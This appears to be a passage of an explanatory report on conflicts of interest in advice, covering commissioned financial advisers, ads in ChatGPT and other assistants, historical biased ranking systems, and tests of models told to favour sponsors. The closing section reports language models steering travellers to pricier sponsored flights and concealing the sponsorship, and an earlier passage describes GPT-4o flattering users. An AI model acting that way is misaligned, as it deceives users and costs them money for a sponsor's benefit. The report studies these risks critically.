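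EIOPA (2025), the European Union's insurance supervisor, coordinated its first mystery shopping exercise, in eight countries, and found that sellers of insurance with an investment component often gave relevant information but needed to improve disclosure and results for consumers. According to Huertas, in *EIOPA publishes results of its first mystery shopping exercise*, these findings rest mainly on the shoppers' perceptions of the sale. Such an exercise can record whether an adviser mentioned a fee, but a shopper's satisfaction is weak evidence of whether the product was any good.

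### What clients actually bought

Sales records avoid some of these problems because they cover real purchases, often by many thousands of people over several years, and don't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation. However, they rarely show what the adviser said or what else the client needed.

Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009) compared US mutual funds sold through brokers with funds bought directly. Anagol and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the broker-sold funds performed worse even before fees, which were also higher. Brokers also did not stop their clients from chasing past returns. The clients were slightly less educated than direct buyers but otherwise broadly similar, so it is hard to blame the worse performance on the clients alone.

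That comparison shows that clients paid more and received worse funds, but it does not show that commissions were the cause. Brokers might have chosen the same funds without commissions. Clients may also value help that a fund's return does not measure, such as reassurance during a market crash or assistance with paperwork.

In *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (2013), Christoffersen, Evans and Musto came closer to isolating the effect of payments to brokers. Using the reports that US funds must file on how they pay brokers, they found that funds that paid more attracted more money, especially through brokers who did not belong to the fund's own company. Funds that gave brokers a larger share of the initial sales charge tended to perform worse afterwards. Ongoing payments from the fund company's revenue did not predict poor performance in the same way, which suggests that the form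 of a payment matters as well as its size.

Even so, a fund that pays brokers well may differ from its rivals in other ways. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoided this problem by studying nearly identical products. A reverse convertible is a bond that pays high interest but can repay the investor in shares, at a loss, if the share price falls far enough. Banks sometimes sold two otherwise identical versions, one of which paid investors less. The inferior version is a dominated product, like the more expensive flight to Mumbai.

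Investors often bought the inferior of two otherwise identical bonds, and brokers typically earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling it, or $112 on a $10,000 investment. Because the bonds were otherwise the same, the choice is hard to explain by a client's taste for risk or a broker's faith in a particular fund manager. Using a model of the market, Egan estimated that investors would earn over one percentage point more, after allowing for risk, if brokers' incentives matched their clients'. However, these bonds are a small and unusually complicated part of the market, and brokers may have less room to mislead clients about simpler products.

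Audits show that commissioned advisers often recommend expensive products, but only the sales data show that larger payments increase sales, even of inferior products.

### The $17 billion estimate

In February 2015 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used this research to estimate how much conflicted advice cost American savers. It concluded that conflicts of interest reduced clients' returns by about one percentage point a year. About $1.7 trillion in individual retirement accounts was invested in products that typically made payments to advisers, so the Council put the total cost at about $17 billion a year.

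The estimate is often repeated without these limits. ideas42, for example, attributes the $17 billion to conflicts of interest in the investment industry generally, but the figure covers only certain retirement accounts. It also comes from multiplication based on earlier studies, not from adding up losses observed in clients' accounts, so its accuracy depends on whether the one percentage point is right.

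For a single saver, a loss of one percentage point a year is small at first and large in the end. Someone who invests $100,000 for 30 years at 6% a year finishes with about $574,000:

100,000 × 1.06³⁰ ≈ 574,000

At 5%, the same investment grows to about $432,000:

100,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 432,000

The difference is only $1,000 in the first year, but after 30 years it is $142,000, or about a quarter of what the saver would have had. Few clients would notice such a loss, because market returns can easily vary by 20 percentage points between years.

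The Investment Company Institute, which represents US fund companies, disputed the White House's figure, arguing that the academic studies used old data and that people who invested through brokers had put most of their money into cheaper and better funds than the calculation implied. This is a reasonable objection to the size of the estimate. If the true loss were half a percentage point, the national total would fall to $8.5 billion and the saver in the example would finish with about $498,000, which is still $76,000 less than with unbiased advice at no extra cost.

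Another objection is that part of the lost return pays for a service. An honest adviser would also charge for the hours a broker spends helping a client choose a pension. On this view, the broker should be compared with an adviser who charges a fair fee, and the loss from the conflict would be smaller than the full percentage point.

### Is conflicted advice better than none?

The most important objection concerns people who would otherwise have had no adviser. Defenders of commissions have long argued that many customers buy useful products only because someone persuades them. Anagol and colleagues quote a 1906 magazine article about American life insurance: "Men do not insure of their own free will." An Indian family with an overpriced policy may be better off than one with no insurance, and Anagol and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to measure this benefit.

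The same argument applies to the $100,000 investment. Suppose that without a broker the client would have kept the money in a bank account earning 2% a year. After 30 years it would have grown to about $181,000. With the conflicted broker, the client finishes with $432,000, which is $251,000 more.

Other clients would have found a good fund on their own, and the broker leaves them $142,000 worse off. In this example, conflicted advice raises clients' average wealth only if more than about 36% of them would otherwise have stayed in cash. Audits and purchase records can't show what people would have done without an adviser.

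*Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) studies a retirement plan that Oregon's public universities offered new employees. The plan included brokers in some years but not in others. When brokers were available, the employees who chose them tended to have less financial experience, so Chalmers and Reuter could identify similar employees who joined when there were no brokers and look at what they did instead.

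Many of them chose target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and become less risky as the investor approaches retirement. Investors need almost no financial knowledge to use these funds. Brokers' clients took similar risk but earned lower returns than they would have in target-date funds, partly because broker fees averaged 0.9% a year.

For these employees, the alternative to a conflicted adviser was a sensible ready-made investment. Their university had already enrolled them in a retirement plan and offered a short list of options, so the result may not hold for people who would otherwise save nothing. The result still weakens the general claim that inexperienced clients need commissioned advisers, because a simple, inexpensive default can serve many of them better.

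## How a payment can reach an AI assistant's answer

A commission can affect a human adviser's recommendation only through the adviser's judgement. Companies can intervene in more places with an AI assistant. They can sell the space below the answer, reorder the product listings the model reads, add a sentence to the system prompt or change the training. The table starts with the route furthest from the answer's wording.

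| Route | Who decides | What the user sees | Trace | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad beside the answer | The operator's ad system, using advertisers' bids | An ad marked as sponsored | Bids, invoices, the user's ad history | In wide use |
| Sponsored agent | The advertiser, within the operator's rules | A chat that opens after a click on an ad | The click and the conversation | OpenAI is testing it |
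| Paid ranking in product data | Whoever ranks the listings | An ordinary recommendation | Ranking records, often at another company | Possible wherever a model reads listings |
| Commission on purchases in the chat | The operator | An ordinary recommendation and a way to buy | A fee on each sale | OpenAI introduced such a fee in 2025 |
| Sponsors named in the system prompt | The operator | An ordinary answer | A sentence in the prompt | Works in tests |
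| Ads written into the answer | An auction that the operator designs | One text, with or without a label | Bids and the rejected drafts | Published designs |
| Training that rewards revenue or engagement | The developer | An ordinary answer | Training records | Technically possible |
| Preference for the developer's own products | The developer, or nobody deliberately | An ordinary answer | Perhaps none | Technically possible |

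### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began showing ads to some US users of ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), gives the example of someone looking up recipes who sees an ad for meal kits. The ad is labeled and appears below the answer. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics.

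In October 2026 OpenAI explained on its *Engineering* blog how it chooses the ads, in a post called *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might match.
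2. A language model trained further for this job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. A series of checks covers each ad's relevance, its likely appeal, OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's budget.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The language model does not set the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
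6. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

Advertisers can influence the matching by describing the kinds of conversation relevant to their product. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also draw on past chats. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose a shoe brand bids $3 a click and has a 4% chance of a click, while a credit card company bids $5 and has a 2% chance. The shoe ad is worth 12 cents and the card ad 10 cents, so the shoe brand wins. It pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the card company's 10 cents. The card company could have won by bidding more than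 $6.

Weighting by relevance therefore limits the influence of money without removing it. The likelihood of a click is also a poor measure of whether a product suits the user, since an expensive loan may attract the people who can least afford it.

OpenAI runs its ad system on separate models and code from the system that writes the answers. The ad system uses the conversation to choose ads, which are not supposed to influence the answer. This separation should keep a bid from affecting an answer while the model is writing it, but it doesn't by itself prevent payments from influencing answers more slowly, through training.

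### From paying for views to paying for results

The way advertisers pay for ChatGPT ads has changed since the launch. At first they had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. OpenAI therefore earned 6 cents each time it showed an ad, whether or not anyone was interested.

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting advertisers pay per click and opened a website where businesses of any size could buy ads (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Its help page suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. To earn as much from an ad as it did at launch, OpenAI would need 2% of the people who see it to click at $3 a click, or 1.2% at $5.

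Advertisers can also report purchases back to OpenAI and have its system find the users most likely to buy. By the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or aimed at purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Many of these advertisers pay for clicks rather than sales, so the payment isn't strictly a commission. But an advertiser can afford to bid more when more of its clicks lead to purchases, which gives OpenAI a growing interest in what its users buy.

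ChatGPT's advertising business has expanded quickly. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the ads were available in 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a report that the US pilot took in over $100 million in six weeks. PPC Land describes the same figure as annualised, meaning what OpenAI would earn in a year at the current pace, which would be only about $11.5 million in six weeks. By 31 August the annualised figure had reached $1 billion. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is at most about a dollar per user per year. The amount per person who sees ads is somewhat higher, because ads appear only in the free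 version and in Go, a cheap subscription.

OpenAI has also been making room for more ads in ChatGPT. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes tests of placements that show several advertisers at once. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a picture ad format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports, citing unnamed sources, that two advertising technology companies are helping to sell unfilled ad space.

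### Ads in other assistants

Google began showing ads in its AI-written search summaries to US mobile users in October 2024, several months before the desktop launch. In early 2026 it began letting brands place offers inside the shopping comparisons of AI Mode, its conversational search, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026). An offer inside a comparison is closer to the advice than an ad below it. However, Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

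Microsoft began placing ads in its chatbot, then called Bing Chat, in 2023. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that ads they paid for could appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write accompanying text to suit the conversation.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user who asks the assistant about hiking might later see an ad for boots. Choosing ads this way requires no change to the assistant's answer, but it makes each conversation more valuable to Meta and so gives the company a reason to keep people talking.

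OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers doctors' medical questions, is free for doctors in the United States and sells advertising to drug and medical device companies. Because the ads are shown to the doctor, the patient who takes the drug may never learn that an advertiser was involved, and usually couldn't judge the prescription anyway.

### Talking to the seller

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing sponsored agents. A user who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can chat with an AI agent that a business sponsors. For example, someone who had asked ChatGPT to compare mattresses could click on one manufacturer's ad and then ask that manufacturer's agent about firmness and delivery.

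A similar format already exists on Meta's platforms. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* describes how the advertising company Smartly lets people click on an ad and chat with a shopping agent in a separate window. Smartly says this produces five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. But Smartly sells the format, and people who choose to chat may already be keener to buy, so the figure doesn't measure how persuasive the agent is.

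A sponsored agent resembles a salesperson in a shop more than a conflicted adviser. Customers know that the salesperson in a Toyota showroom won't recommend a Honda, and can discount the advice. But users of a sponsored agent may forget that they are talking to a seller. They may have spent ten minutes comparing mattresses with ChatGPT, which was impartial, before moving to a manufacturer's agent that writes in much the same way.

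### Product listings and purchases

A model's training text doesn't contain today's prices, so a shopping assistant usually looks products up in a search index or a retailer's catalogue. Suppose a catalogue contains 200 pairs of headphones and the search passes only the top ten to the model. If a manufacturer pays to move its pair from 40th place to third, that pair gains a chance of being recommended. The pair that was tenth drops to eleventh and loses its chance, even if it is better.

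The model may then choose the best of the ten without any bias of its own. Its instructions would not look suspicious, because the payment affected the list before the model saw it. The model is like an honest adviser whose employer has sold places on the list of approved funds. To find the payment, an investigator would have to examine how the search service ranks products, and that service may belong to another company.

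OpenAI asks retailers for product data, which it can use for different purposes. Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* describes a tool that automatically turns a retailer's catalogue into ads. These ads are labelled and appear below the answer, so supplying a catalogue for them is not the same as paying for a better place in ChatGPT's own recommendations.

In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI also announced that US users could buy some products in the chat and that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase. It said the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed, and that products sold there would get no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each offered checkout in the chat, along with price, availability and quality.

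OpenAI said the rule was for the user's convenience, and buying without opening another website is convenient. But the rule could also favour a merchant that pays OpenAI over one that doesn't. It affects where the user buys a given pair of headphones, not which pair ChatGPT recommends, so the possible harm is mostly a higher price or worse service.

Charging every seller the same percentage would not remove the conflict. If both airlines in the Mumbai example paid the booking website 10%, it would earn $60 on the cheaper ticket and $135 on the more expensive one. The website would still earn $75 more if the traveller spent $750 more than necessary.

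### Sponsors in the system prompt

The operator can also ask the model to favour particular sellers, as Wu and colleagues did in their test with a few sentences in the system prompt. This requires no auction or new software, and an operator can add the request and remove it the same day.

An operator could get much the same result without mentioning money. It might call the sponsors "trusted partners", describe their products at greater length than other products, or tell the model to mention them first. A developer whose model runs on the booking website might not know which of these partners had paid.

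Such an instruction is not always deceptive. Users don't expect a hotel's own chatbot to recommend a competitor. The conflict matters when users believe the assistant is comparing all the options for them, as they would with a general assistant or a website that claims to find the best deal.

The user sees only the answer, but the prompt is at least written in ordinary language. A regulator with the power to demand the prompt could read the instruction, find out when the operator added it, and rerun the same conversations without it.

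### Auctioning the answer itself

Before ChatGPT carried any ads, OpenAI discussed placing them within or alongside its answers, according to reporting that Search Engine Land relays in *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships*. It chose to put them outside the answers. OpenAI does alter the wording of some ads, but this doesn't change the answers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now rewrite an advertiser's headline or translate its text to make the ad more relevant.

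Economists and computer scientists have nevertheless worked out how a company could sell influence over the answer. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, propose an auction in which advertisers bid on whole answers. The platform chooses the probabilities π with which it gives each possible answer y, so as to maximise

E[Σ vᵢ(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

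The first term is the average value of the answer to all the advertisers, where vᵢ(y) is what answer y is worth to advertiser i. The second term is a penalty for departing from π₀, the probabilities with which the model would give each answer if there were no advertisers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The platform sets τ, which determines how heavily that distance counts against the value to the advertisers.

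The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(Σ vᵢ(y) / τ)

Advertisers' bids multiply the probability that the model would ordinarily give each answer. The platform can do this without retraining the model. It can generate several draft answers, calculate what each is worth to the advertisers, and pick one at random, weighted by those values. Under the payment rule, each advertiser does best by truthfully reporting how much it values each answer.

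Suppose that, without advertisers, the model would recommend the $600 flight to Mumbai 95% of the time and the $1,350 flight 5% of the time. The airline selling the $1,350 flight is willing to pay up to $135 for the recommendation, and the other airline bids nothing.

| τ | Chance that the assistant recommends the $1,350 flight |
|---|---|
| No advertising | 5% |
| $100 | 17% |
| $50 | 44% |
| $25 | 92% |

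With τ at $50, for example, the bid multiplies the weight of the expensive flight by exp(135/50), or about 14.9, raising it from 0.05 to 0.74. The cheaper flight's weight stays at 0.95, so the expensive flight's share of the total rises from 5% to 44%. By Qiu and Mei's measure, the commercial influence is 39 percentage points.

A rival bid reduces the effect. If the cheaper airline also offers 10% of its fare, or $60, the chance that the assistant recommends the more expensive airline falls from 44% to 19%. This agrees with Inderst and Ottaviani's finding that commissions distort advice most when the alternative pays nothing. The cheaper airline must now pay to protect a recommendation it would otherwise have received free.

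The formula doesn't include the $750 that the traveller loses. The penalty measures how far the answers have moved, not how much harm the change does, so it protects users only to the extent that the unsponsored model already gives good advice. A model that would never recommend a predatory loan won't do so in this auction, however high the bid, because the auction multiplies the model's original probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero. But if the model occasionally recommends one by mistake, a lender can pay to make it recommend such loans often.

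### What training can build in

A developer can reward a model during training for answers that people rate as helpful, and could add revenue to that reward. Suppose raters score the cheap flight 0.9 and the expensive one 0.6, and only the expensive one earns the company $135. Training would favour the expensive flight if $100 of revenue counted for more than about 0.22 points of helpfulness.

After such training, the model could recommend sponsors without any instruction, so an investigator who read the system prompt would find no sign of this. The evidence would be in the developer's training records, or in a comparison with an earlier version of the model if one still existed.

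It is technically possible to train an assistant on the revenue its answers generate, but OpenAI's head of monetisation told reporters in May 2026 that ads "do not influence the core organic model", Axios reported. OpenAI does use data on clicks and purchases to improve its choice of ads. The company therefore already has the data that revenue-based training would require, but that is not evidence that it uses the data for the assistant's answers.

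Engagement can influence a model even when no advertiser is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model's behaviour resembled catering, in which human advisers endorse a client's mistake to keep the business.

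OpenAI did not intend the flattery, and people noticed it within days because it was obvious. A slight preference for answers that lead to purchases would be much harder to spot. Advertising could also strengthen the reward for long conversations, because each further answer is another chance to show an ad.

### The developer's own products

Finally, a developer gains when its assistant recommends the developer's own products. Suppose a user of the free version asks ChatGPT how to get rid of the ads. The user could buy a Plus subscription, switch to another assistant, or use the free option described in OpenAI's launch post, which is to turn the ads off and accept fewer messages a day. An answer that mentioned only the subscription would be accurate and would earn OpenAI the most.

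When an assistant favours its own developer's products, no outside company pays, so there is no bid or invoice to find, and a rule that requires labels on ads may not apply. The developer may not even have decided to promote them. The model may favour them simply because the developer's own documents describe them in more detail than the training text describes any other products.

Researchers could put the same question to assistants from several companies and see whether each recommends its own maker's products over competitors'. Even a clear pattern would not show the cause, since each model might have more information about its maker's products. The Dutch bank advisers who favoured car loans were in a position comparable to the assistants', since only their employers profited from the sale.

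## Earlier software that gave paid recommendations

Companies built commercial interests into recommendation software long before language models existed. Airlines, a medical records company, hotel websites and Google have all run systems that ranked or suggested options in ways that earned the company money, while users had reason to think the systems were neutral. Regulators eventually intervened in every case, and some of the outcomes have been on record for decades.

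### Flights on the travel agent's screen

In the 1970s American Airlines and United Airlines began putting computer terminals in travel agents' offices. American's system, Sabre, and United's, Apollo, let agents look up flights on many airlines, book them and print the tickets. By the mid-1980s, agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used Sabre and agencies with 27% used Apollo, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Few agencies had more than one system.

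The ruling gives a hypothetical example of how an owner could favour its own flights. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at noon and United has one at 12:25. Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights when it sorts the list, so it treats Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first.

The screen still displayed the true departure times, so an alert agent could see that Frontier's flight was closer to what the customer wanted. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a penalty could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see. An internal American Airlines analysis from the early 1980s found that agents chose the first flight listed more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. Some of this pattern would also appear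 with a fair ranking, which would put the most suitable flights first.

A 1983 analysis for United found that the airline earned 13% more from a travel agency that used Apollo, its own system, than from one that used another airline's system, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. United argued that about half of this was business it would otherwise have lost to the other airline's system. Not all of the gain came from the ranking, since agents also got better seat information and boarding passes for the owner's flights.

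Estimates of the extra profit vary widely. Consultants hired by 11 competing airlines put it at more than $500 million each for United and American between 1978 and 1990. United put its own at about $42 million, all of it earned before the end of 1984. GAO made no estimate because it considered the data too poor. These figures exclude what passengers lost by taking less convenient flights.

Some competitors suffered more directly. After New York Air added flights between LaGuardia and Detroit, a route that mattered to American, those flights dropped to the bottom of the Sabre screen. New York Air cancelled all eight of its Detroit flights. American also excluded Continental's discount fares on 49 routes from Sabre.

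After travel agents and competing airlines complained to Congress, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, and the Justice Department began to investigate in 1982. American's president, Bob Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of Sabre. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig (2014) uses the term "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why a company would build an expensive algorithm if it can't bias it in its own favour.

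The Board's rules, which took effect in November 1984, prohibited systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights on their main displays. Sandvig notes that system operators also had to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight given to each, to anyone who asked. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

### How the airlines worked around the rules

The owners had charged other airlines to be listed, usually charging their closest competitors the most. The 1984 rules required equal fees. United and American complied by setting uniform fees that were several times higher than before for some airlines, though lower for others. GAO agreed with the Justice Department that it was unclear whether the new fees were far above the cost of the service.

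Some systems also began offering travel agents biased secondary displays, which the rules did not cover. The government first tried persuasion. Dole (1985), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems*, announced that United, American and TWA would voluntarily remove deliberate bias from their integrated displays, which list several airlines' flights together. In 1992 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, banned biased secondary displays.

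Other forms of bias were harder to prohibit. A system could use a ranking criterion that named no airline but still favored the system's owner. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes two examples from the Apollo system.

Apollo's ranking relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the requested time. Suppose a traveller asks to leave at 9:00. One option leaves at 9:05 and takes seven hours, with a change of planes. Another leaves at 9:40 and takes five hours, with one stop but no change of planes. Apollo could list the slower journey first. This helped United and US Airways, which sent many passengers through connecting hubs, and hurt airlines such as Alaska and Midwest Express, which did not.

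Apollo also ranked connections on a single airline above connections between two airlines. Frontier flew jets into Denver, United's hub, competing with a small airline that flew propeller planes under United's code. Apollo counted a trip on the small airline and then United as a single-airline connection, but a trip on Frontier and then United as a connection between two airlines. Frontier complained that its flights appeared so low in the listings that many agents never learned of them.

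Travellers generally prefer to stay with one airline, so this criterion had a legitimate purpose. The Department allowed it but required each system to offer at least one display without it. It also required every display to either give weight to total travel time or favour flights without a change of planes. It postponed a decision on a broader rule that would have required all displays to reflect consumers' preferences. Five years earlier, it had doubted that there was a single best way to rank flights.

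The owners also had advantages beyond the ranking. A later GAO report describes differences in the systems' design that may have made it easier and more reliable to book a seat on the owner's airline than on another. United, American and the operators of their reservation systems said these differences had little effect on bookings, but the operators promised to eliminate them.

Still, the rules seem to have achieved a good deal. GAO found that the rules reduced the extra ticket revenue the owners earned from their systems. By 1987 the trade magazine *Flight International* considered the US systems about as neutral as anyone could reasonably expect.

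American separated from Sabre in March 2000, which removed Sabre's main reason to favour American's flights, though an independent system could still sell better positions to airlines. The Department of Transportation cited changes in the industry when it let most of the rules lapse on 31 January 2004. The ban on display bias lasted six more months. The Department kept its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

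### Opioid prompts in medical records

Practice Fusion, a company in San Francisco, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. Such software can also compare a patient's record with a set of criteria during a consultation and, if they match, prompt the doctor to consider something such as a test or a treatment.

Practice Fusion requested and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create a prompt that would lead doctors to prescribe the maker's extended-release opioids, according to the law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). The settlement identified the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X".

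Drug companies helped decide which patients would trigger the sponsored prompts, and the criteria did not always reflect accepted medical standards, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports. In some cases the companies also drafted the wording, according to DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc. to Pay $145 Million*.

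Apollo reordered flights that a customer had already asked about, but a prompt could suggest a treatment the doctor had not been considering. The prompt also looked like medical guidance, so a doctor had little reason to suspect that a drug company had helped design it.

Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to a $145 million settlement (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, 2020). Federal prosecutors in Vermont described the scheme in court documents they released at a news conference in January 2020 (Ring, *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*, 2020). The case was the first criminal action against a medical records company.

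About $26 million of the $145 million was criminal fines and forfeitures, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). The rest settled civil claims, including some over false statements about what the software could do. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case if Practice Fusion accepted compliance rules and monitoring. Allscripts, which bought the company in 2018, said the misconduct took place before the purchase.

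In the earlier model of a paid adviser, a $26 million penalty outweighs a $1 million payment if the chance of discovery is above about 4%. Practice Fusion may have thought the chance was lower, or may never have made the calculation.

The harm to patients is harder to establish. DocWire News reports that doctors wrote many prescriptions after receiving sponsored prompts between 2014 and 2019. But some of those patients would have received the same drug anyway.

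### Hotels ranked by commission

Hotel booking websites usually earn a commission on each booking, and some hotels pay a higher rate than others. Suppose a website ranks hotels by the commission it expects to earn each time it shows them. Two hotels both charge £100 a night. The first pays 15%, and 5% of people who see it book a room, so showing it earns the website 75p on average. The second pays 25%, and only 4% of people who see it book a room, but showing it earns £1 on average. The website ranks the second hotel higher, although people are less likely to book it.

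Edelman's *Impact of OTA Bias and Consolidation on Consumers* describes booking sites that gave their most prominent positions, often marked as "recommended", to the hotels that paid the most. When many hotels compete for these positions, commissions can rise sharply even if travellers book no more rooms in total. The default order matters because, as Eisfeld notes in a study of Expedia, most clicks and purchases happen under it.

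Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating hotel sites in October 2017 and took enforcement action in June 2018. In February 2019, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago gave the CMA formal undertakings. They agreed to explain how hotels' commissions affected the order of search results, according to Pinsent Masons' *Hotel booking sites to address consumer law concerns*, but they did not have to stop using commission in the ranking.

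By September 2019 the CMA reported that all six companies had made the agreed changes. The CMA's *Online hotel booking* records that another 25 sites and hotel chains had signed up to the same principles, which also covered hidden charges and pressure selling. This is evidence that the companies complied, but it doesn't show whether travellers noticed the explanations or chose better hotels.

### Google's own services

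In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price comparison service on its general search results pages in 13 European countries. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) explains that Google displayed results from its own service prominently. Competing services appeared as ordinary links, which Google's ranking algorithms could push down the page. The Commission had opened its investigation in 2010 after complaints from competitors.

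Google appealed twice and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the final judgment in September 2024, more than seven years after the fine (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). Cole and Salis stress in *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* that the court condemned Google's conduct as discriminatory in the particular circumstances of the case. The court did not impose a general ban on companies favouring their own services.

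By then the EU had passed a broader law, the Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has prohibited Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Google said it complied, and a year later confirmed it had made no further changes.

The European Commission disagreed, finding in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a decision of 23 July, that Google still favoured its shopping comparison service, as well as its services for flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine for this was €460 million, or 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet takes in that much in about eleven and a half hours, and the violation had lasted 28 months. The Commission also ordered Google to stop or face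 further penalties. The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results.

### What outsiders could see, and what the remedies changed

Airlines that lost bookings could see where their flights appeared on a travel agent's screen, and shopping sites could see where they appeared in Google's results. A hotel can see its position on a booking site and knows what commission it pays, but it doesn't know what its competitors pay. Practice Fusion's prompts were much harder for outsiders to detect because they appeared in private consultations. Doctors saw the prompts but not the payment behind them, and patients might not have seen either.

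An AI assistant's answer is also private, and it may not include a ranked list where a competitor could see its own drop from third place to eleventh. But outsiders can test an assistant repeatedly, which they could not easily do with a prompt in a patient's medical record.

No regulator compared a rule about the ranking with a label on the same system, so these cases don't prove that the rule works better. The airline case suggests that it might. The screens always displayed the true departure times, so an agent could see when a less convenient flight came first, yet the owners still gained from the bias. The 1984 rules changed the order, which reduced that gain even when agents were inattentive. The hotel undertakings didn't change the order, so they could help only travellers who read the explanation and acted on it.

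Bias clearly moved elsewhere after the airline rules, much as Indian insurance agents switched to other high-commission policies when they had to disclose their commission on one type. The evidence from Google is less clear. The 2026 decision covers many more services than the 2017 one, but Google may have favoured some of them all along. There is too little evidence to say whether bias moved in the cases of the hotel sites and Practice Fusion.

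A ban on naming sponsors in an assistant's system prompt could fail the same way as the ban on ranking flights by airline. An operator could tell the model to prefer hotels that offer instant confirmation, knowing that most of its sponsors offer it and most of their competitors do not. Rerunning the conversations without the instruction would show how much it helped the sponsors, but the operator could reply that travellers like instant confirmation, which may well be true.

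## Tests of language models told to favour sponsors

An operator can use one sentence in the system prompt to tell a model to favour a sponsor. In the Mumbai test, published in April 2026, Wu and colleagues examined whether 23 models would follow such an instruction. The randomly chosen sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other flight cost $500 to $699. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

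The researchers also ran several related tests. The table gives the results for four leading models of late 2025, averaged over the conditions in which each model ran:

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight after the traveller had chosen another | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
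| Kept quiet about the sponsorship when doing so | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
| Advertised a study service to someone who wanted help with a maths problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
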